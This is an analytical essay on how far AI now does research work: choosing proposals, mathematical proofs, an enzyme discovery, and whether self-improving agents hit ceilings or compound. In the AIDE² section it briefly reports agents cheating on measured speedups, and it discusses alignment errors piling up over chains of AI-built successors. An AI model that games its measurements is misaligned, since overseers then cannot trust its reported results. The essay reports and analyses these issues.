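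*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that models had much weaker judgement on a different task, choosing between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were given with strong confidence and were at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

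Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Being good at carrying out tasks apparently didn't make their choices match the preferences of safety researchers.

However, TASTE has only 92 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten points either way, and even Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are among the 92, it got only about four of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. That looks more like a specific bias than a general lack of judgement, and it may be easy to correct. A commenter on the LessWrong post about TASTE calculated that the researchers spent only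 about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used little text and couldn't search the web.

More fundamentally, nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with researchers and can't show who was right. Together with Anthropic's figures, the test suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step within a project, but there is no clear sign yet that they can choose between projects as well as experts.

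### Checking and explaining

Software now does much of the checking in mathematics. Aaronson writes that the Lean versions of the VP ≠ VNP proofs certify them well beyond what journals normally demand. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. In programming, Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human reviewers have become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than they can read it.

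People are furthest behind in explaining results. The day after OpenAI released its 372 papers, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Two weeks earlier, Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…*, had reported the same trouble with a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. AI also helps with explanation. When Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of what one central part of the Unique Games proof achieved, she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which assembled one from claims scattered across the paper.

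Until someone recognises a new principle in a proof, people can't apply it to other problems, though a later model trained on the proof might be able to.

### The spanning-tree algorithm

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called the minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had long wanted a method of finding it that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the number of links, *m*. The best such method came "ridiculously close", in Aaronson's words, with a running time that had an extra factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The problem was important for theory but had almost no practical urgency.

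On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solved the problem its title describes. They write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they checked the proof carefully, then simplified and clarified it. This account is fairly credible, because researchers seldom have a reason to understate their own part in a famous result.

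The AI's idea completed the proof, but earlier researchers had set up much of the problem and worked out which missing piece would be sufficient. The proof counts how often an algorithm compares the costs of two links. If *m* links form a single ring, for example, the answer leaves out the most expensive one, and finding it takes *m* − 1 comparisons. According to *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026), Khanna and his co-authors proved that a fixed multiple of *m* comparisons is enough for any network. An older result by Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran then gives the running time.

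Other researchers used the idea before the month was over. One follow-up gave an explicit limit of 944*m* comparisons. Bosagh Zadeh adapted a central part of the proof to reduce this to 5.824*m*, and proved that some networks require more than 1.641*m*. This quick reuse suggests that people could understand the idea after the authors had rewritten it. It doesn't show that the idea was radical, since a good recombination can be just as reusable.

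### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Credit for the second discovery is harder to divide because the people involved disagree about what happened. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, or roughly ten years for one person working full time.

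Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim that Claude had led the discovery. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched this work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

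A more ordinary explanation is that two teams looking for unusual patterns in the same kind of data may find the same one, as has often happened in science. The agents' instructions and a record of who narrowed the search, and when, would help settle the matter. The agents did most of the discovery if they chose which kind of enzyme to look for, but if people told them, then people framed the problem and the agents did an enormous amount of searching.

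Either way, a human team had apparently found the same system independently, so this is weak evidence that AI can discover things people would miss. The discovery was also incomplete in early October, because nobody knew what the system does.

### Whether the division will last

One argument for a lasting division is that AI has broader knowledge than people but less depth. A model is trained on text from every field, so it can match a tool from one field to a problem in another. An OpenAI model did this when it applied algebraic number theory to Erdős's question about distances. A person may know only one field but has thought about it for decades, and has reasons to care about some questions more than others. Moshkovitz pictures a future that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" and AI to help check and implement them.

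However, her own experience suggests that depth offers little protection. She had spent about two years on the spanning-tree problem and much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, and AI settled both within seven weeks. AI can now produce long, intricate arguments too. But depth could also mean knowing a field well enough to tell which questions will lead somewhere, and the TASTE results give some support to the idea that this kind of depth offers protection.

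People's role in choosing aims may last longer because it depends on who has the authority to decide. Even if a model became better than any mathematician at predicting which problems will prove fruitful, people would still have to decide what they want to know and what they are willing to pay for. But they could keep that authority without contributing any of the ideas.

The opposing view is that the boundary between human and AI work is still moving. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Its own figures for coding, experiments and next steps all rose within a year. But it also admits that more computing power and data might not give models the judgement of a great researcher.

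AI is clearly taking on more of the work at stages where results come back quickly. Progress will probably be slower in choosing problems, because it takes years to learn whether a choice was good. This limit need not be permanent, since developers could train a model on the scientific literature, which records what became of many past problems. A direct test would be to have models pose new questions and ask specialists some years later how many of them are important.

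### What judgement is worth when execution is cheap

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, use a simple model to work out what happens to people's skills when a tool takes over the execution. A worker improves a piece of work step by step. At each step, the worker finds an opportunity for improvement with probability *γ*, which they call opportunity judgement. Acting on it brings a net benefit *M*, and the worker can then look for another opportunity. If the worker finds none, the process ends. The expected value *V* of the whole process is therefore

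*V* = *γ*(*M* + *V*), which gives *V* = *γM* / (1 − *γ*).

A tool that makes execution easier or better raises *M*. The following invented figures compare three researchers before and after a tool multiplies *M* by ten.

| Chance of finding the next opportunity, *γ* | Value with *M* = 1 | Value with *M* = 10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 | 81 |

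In this model, when execution takes few resources, judging opportunities well becomes more valuable and skill in execution matters less. The researcher with the best judgement gains nine times as much as the one with the worst.

Agrawal and colleagues separate this from payoff judgement, the ability to know which action to take in a given situation, such as choosing a treatment after a diagnosis. In research, it might mean knowing whether a disappointing result calls for a better experiment or a new hypothesis. The agents in the shadow evaluations were poor at this. A tool usually makes payoff judgement more valuable too, unless people put in so much less effort that total output falls.

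The example assumes that the tool leaves *γ* unchanged, but the two sides of the debate disagree about whether it does. Suppose an AI finds the next opportunity with probability 0.95 and notices everything that any of the three researchers would notice. The value is then 19*M* whichever researcher uses it, and their judgement adds nothing. If each researcher notices some opportunities that the AI misses, their judgement still adds value. Finding half of the missed opportunities raises *γ* from 0.95 to 0.975 and the value from 19*M* to 39*M*. People's contribution therefore depends more on whether they notice different things from AI than on whether their judgement is better.

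Another limit of the model is that every improvement is worth the same amount. It therefore describes refinement well but cannot represent radical discovery, in which a single idea can be worth more than all the previous steps together.

### Crediting people only for what AI cannot reproduce

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) proposes that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. A person could still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept, organising a theory or taking responsibility for the result. Guo compares AI to a high-speed train, which carries a mathematician much further but doesn't choose the destination. He would apply the same standard to every paper rather than try to detect who had used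 AI.

Under this rule, Khanna, Putterman and Song would get credit for choosing the problem and taking responsibility for the proof. They might get little for making it readable, because Guo lists rewriting an argument among AI's strengths. This seems harsh, since so few of the October proofs were readable. People would also get less credit with each new model. In August 2026 Guo still counted creating concepts as a human contribution, but the strange code in the Unique Games proof may already be a counterexample.

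It is also hard to establish what AI can reproduce, because that depends heavily on the prompt. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers who used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways on one problem. To apply Guo's rule, a judge would have to rerun the model several times without either team's guidance, before the published proofs enter its training data.

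## What this means for how far self-improving agents can go

People still choose most of the questions and judge many of the answers, so an agent that improves itself may eventually need something it can't supply itself. How far it gets before then depends on which parts of itself it can change. Editing skills changes only a small part of an agent, rewriting its code changes much more, and training a successor can change nearly everything.

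### Three ceilings

A ceiling is the level of performance that an improvement loop approaches but does not pass. The comparison below covers the three kinds of loop, where *M* is the base model, *h* is the harness and *E* is the verifier.

| Loop | What it changes | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Refining a skill library | The skills in *h* | *M*, *E* and the rest of *h* |
| Rewriting the agent's own code | Any part of *h* | *M* and *E* |
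| Training a successor | *M*, and often *h* too | The supply of computing power, and the standard for a better successor |

An agent that can rewrite all its code can in principle improve at least as much as one that can only edit its skills, because it can edit its skills too. A skill mostly gives the model advice, such as to keep its notes short, while the harness's code determines how much of the agent's history goes into each prompt. In practice, a self-improvement loop may do worse with more freedom because there are more ways for it to go wrong.

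The third ceiling is the hardest to locate. According to Chen and colleagues, a system that trains on data or rewards it generates itself can improve only as far as their quality allows. They see three limits on open-ended self-improvement: the need for evidence from outside the system, the tendency of models trained on their own output to lose variety, and the available computing power.

### A loop that closes half the gap

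Suppose a skill library starts with a score of 50, and no skill could take this base model above 80. If each round of refinement closes half the remaining gap, the scores after three rounds are 65, 72.5 and 76.25. In general, if *s*₀ is the starting score, *c* the ceiling and *r* the share of the gap that each round closes, the score after *n* rounds is

*s*ₙ = *c* − (*c* − *s*₀)(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

After ten rounds the score is 79.97, and further rounds can add at most 0.03 points because the ceiling is 80. Only a better model or a new principle can raise that ceiling. If someone switches to a better model after the third round and the ceiling rises to 90, the next round alone raises the score from 76.25 to 83.1. With the old model, all future rounds together could have added only 3.75 points.

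These numbers are invented, and real curves are harder to read. SkillOpt's one to four accepted edits are too few to show the shape of a curve. A loop's own scores can also rise without real improvement, as Ren found. A curve may flatten because of noise or a local optimum, and a better search could then still raise the score with the same model.

### AIDE² and its seven rewrites

A longer curve comes from the second kind of loop. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that has one research agent rewrite the code of another. The inner agent receives a program and a score to improve, and edits the program until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. The outer agent reads the code and results of earlier versions of the inner agent and proposes a rewrite. The system then grades the new version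 on *T* tasks in machine learning, contest programming and the design of agent harnesses:

*g*(*a*) = (*r*₁ + … + *r*_T) / *T*,

where *rₜ* is the score of agent *a*'s solution to task *t* on data the agent never saw. If the grade beats the best so far, the new version becomes the one that the outer agent edits next. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7 throughout.

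In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven raised the grade, which went from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two repeat runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Every version had the same budget, so the gains didn't come from a larger one.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested three versions on benchmarks that had played no part in the run.

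| Benchmark (higher is better) | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest programming) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

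The gains were real and carried over to new tasks. Two of the benchmarks also used different base models, so improvements to a harness can still help with models other than the one that produced them. The comparison with Weco's staff is less impressive on ALE-Bench, where even the starting agent scored slightly higher than the production agent.

In the table, version 47 already contains five of the seven accepted rewrites. On three of the four benchmarks, its score differs from version 85's by less than the measurement error. On ALE-Bench, the first five rewrites produced about 70% of the total gain, whereas in the halving model the first five of seven rounds would produce 98%. So this curve flattens, as the model predicts, though perhaps less sharply. One run is not enough to establish a general pattern.

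Version 85 combines known techniques in a new way. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. Version 85 maintains solutions in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, and mostly chooses among them with a standard rule from 2002 that balances how well a style has done against how seldom the agent has tried it. Every five steps, it also continues the best solution in a different style. It therefore searches less greedily than the starting agent, even though the loop that produced it accepted only higher grades.

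The new version also summarises its history instead of copying all of it into every prompt, which made prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter. A skill could hardly have made that change. Srikanth and colleagues found that another addition, a rule meant to stop the agent from picking solutions with lucky scores, had never changed which solution the agent picked.

The agents cheated less as the loop progressed, even though rewarding grades might be expected to encourage cheating. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write fast programs for graphics chips, then put the programs into real training code. Most of the measured speedup vanished, or the program crashed, in 55% of cases for the starting agent and 32% for version 85. The researchers can't say which rewrites were responsible for the drop.

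### Whether the gains compound

Recursive self-improvement requires each gain to make the system better at producing further gains. The eight-day run didn't test this, because Weco's production agent proposed every rewrite and never changed itself.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They started from version 47 and had either version 47 or the production agent propose the next 50 rewrites, with three runs for each. The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the production agent. The runs with version 47 got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, and those with the production agent after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

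The original run, which continued from the same version, had ended at 0.778. Three sets of runs ended near 0.78, which looks like a plateau for this base model and these tasks. But individual runs varied, and the best of many noisy grades tends to rise even without real improvement.

A small extension of the halving model shows why compounding is hard to detect early. Let the first round bring a gain of 15, and let each later round bring *k* times the gain of the one before. After *n* rounds the total gain is

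15(1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*), or 15*n* if *k* = 1.

In the halving model, *k* is 0.5. The other rows need a measure with no upper limit, such as the speed of research, because a test score cannot exceed 100%.

| *k* | Total gain after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 98 | 150 |
| 1 | 45 | 150 | None |
| 1.2 | 55 | 389 | None |

After three rounds, a loop that will eventually stop improving (*k* = 0.9) has gained almost as much as one that will keep improving at a steady pace (*k* = 1). With noisy grades and only a handful of accepted rewrites, nobody could tell the two apart. AIDE² shows that an agent can improve another agent's code, but it doesn't show whether *k* is above or below 1.

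### Whether AI needs leaps to advance

If refinement has a limit that only a new principle can raise, it matters how often progress in AI has depended on new principles. Anthropic argues that it rarely has. Ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It says AI is already good at this work, so AI could automate most of what moves the field forward without ever having a great idea. Clark (2026) made the same case a month earlier in *Import AI 455*, but he also co-wrote Anthropic's piece, so the two are not independent. In May he thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas but might not need to.

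Measurements of efficiency point the other way. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) studied which inventions had reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given level. They trained small models with and without various improvements, then extrapolated to the scale of training in 2023. Together, the improvements they could account for made training 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer.

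| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | About 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. For the first two changes together, the calculation is

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 = (5.86 + 1.31) / 8.12 = 88%.

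An earlier estimate was much lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the Transformer's advantage at a factor of 7 out of a total of about 20,000, or 20% of the progress on the same logarithmic scale. It said this could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to benefit from more computing. Gundlach and colleagues found that it did. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

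Their 88% still depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the leading models of 2023 were thousands of times larger. The total also leaves out gains from better training data (at most 3 times) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (about 1.7 times), because the published estimates are so uncertain. Including both in full would lower the 88% only to about 74%. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only the first stage of training. Much of the recent progress has come from later training and from agents' harnesses, where small improvements may matter more.

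A large gain can also come from a refinement. The second change in the table corrected a rule from 2020 that had led developers to make models too big for the amount of text they trained on. It is a refinement by the definition used here because it changed a ratio, and an agent with enough computing power could have found it by running experiments. But those experiments would have had to be large. The old and new rules give similar results on small models, so a loop that tests ideas in five minutes would have produced little evidence for the new one. That leaves the Transformer, which is either a recombination or a transformation depending on how one describes it.

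The growth of computing also supports Anthropic's argument. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that over about a decade, the computing used for training grew 10-million-fold, while better algorithms brought a 22,000-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, computing contributed roughly 60% of the combined increase. Scaling up is the routine work Anthropic has in mind, though automated researchers would still need somebody to build the chips and power stations.

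The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Small improvements and more computing can produce a lot of progress once the field has a principle like the Transformer, and much of the Transformer's value appeared only because people kept scaling it up. But the gains from small improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested on small models, training became 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. This is some reason to expect diminishing returns from automating small improvements alone. Anthropic says that if progress stalls, further progress may require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. The mathematical results of 2026 make it less safe to assume that such an idea would have to come from a person.

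### The share of work that stays slow

Even if progress doesn't require leaps, the parts of research that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. Suppose a 100-day project consists of 95 days of coding, experiments and analysis, and 5 days of people choosing what to do and judging the results. If AI does the 95 days' work 50 times faster, that work takes 1.9 days and the whole project takes 6.9. The share of the time spent on people's judgement rises from 5% to 72%.

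Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If *f* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

With *f* = 0.95 and *s* = 50, the speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.019), or about 14.5. It never exceeds 1/0.05 = 20, however large *s* becomes.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Upper limit |
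|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

Speeding up 99% of the work instead of 95% raises the limit on overall speedup fivefold, so the limit depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure. Anthropic describes setting directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If only that part stays slow, the limit would be about 11 times at 9% and 100 times at 1%.

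In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. If output per person approximates speed, a fourfold gain would mean that AI was speeding up at least 75% of the work. The 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's coding test can't be used as *s*, because it measures how fast Claude's program ran, not how fast Claude worked.

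Anthropic also discusses Amdahl's law. Besides the bottleneck in code review, it reports that staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. Yet it also says its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires research taste. Amdahl's law doesn't support that by itself. With *f* fixed at 95%, better models can bring the speed-up closer to 20 but not past it. The speed-up keeps growing only if each new model also takes over some of the remaining 5%.

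The formula is too rigid because it treats a project as a fixed list of tasks. One person may direct many projects at once, or test twenty ideas with cheap experiments instead of using careful judgement to choose the best one. But some delays don't depend on people. A two-month training run still takes two months when an agent starts it, unless the agent finds a faster method or gets more chips.

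### What Clark, Lambert and Google DeepMind expect

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. His estimate for 2027 was 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He expects to see it first with models well behind the frontier, since the best ones cost far more and embody the work of many people. According to ForkLog, if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has some deficiency and that progress needs human invention.

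Some of the evidence Clark had in May was not very favourable. On PostTrainBench, agents take small models that have had only basic training and try to make them more useful. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%. Clark also saw the absence of anything as striking as AlphaGo's move 37 in ten years as weak evidence against machine creativity. Mathematical proofs later in the year have largely undermined that evidence.

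Clark's essay also warns about long chains of successors. If a method for keeping a model's behaviour in line with people's intentions is 99.9% accurate, and each generation inherits the errors of the last, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations (0.999⁵⁰) and about 61% after 500. This assumes that no generation repairs earlier errors. If that holds, safety could limit self-improvement well before ideas run out.

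In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development but thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential. In the extended model above, that means a *k* of around 1. He says an explosion requires a closed loop that amplifies itself and loses no efficiency as it runs, and he doubts that any of these conditions will hold. He argues that improvements get harder to find as systems become more complex, and that adding more agents brings more repetition.

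Lambert also argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. He estimates that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. AIDE² partly answers this, because its agents improved on several kinds of task at once, including weather forecasting, which was not part of the run. But each task had a clear score. Lambert wrote in March, before most of the year's strongest results, though few of those results bear on whether agents can balance many goals.

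Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, though AI is automating some components while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate.

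On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In Faisal (2026), *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he does not claim that the loop runs on its own, and says that people will keep overseeing it.

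The two statements probably differ because they use different standards, not because anything changed over those few weeks. Argon, the subject of the October report, was also the first of the four models whose quick release Kavukcuoglu was explaining. Kavukcuoglu applies the term to AI that helps people design, train and debug the next model, which is a much weaker condition than gains that produce further gains. By Amdahl's law, if AI did a quarter of the work 50 times faster, the whole process would be only 1.3 times as fast. An engineer whose task fell in that quarter would see an enormous change, while a safety team measuring the whole process might find nothing significant. Four releases in five weeks don't settle the question, since the models differ partly in how they trade speed against depth, and a company can release several versions of one advance.
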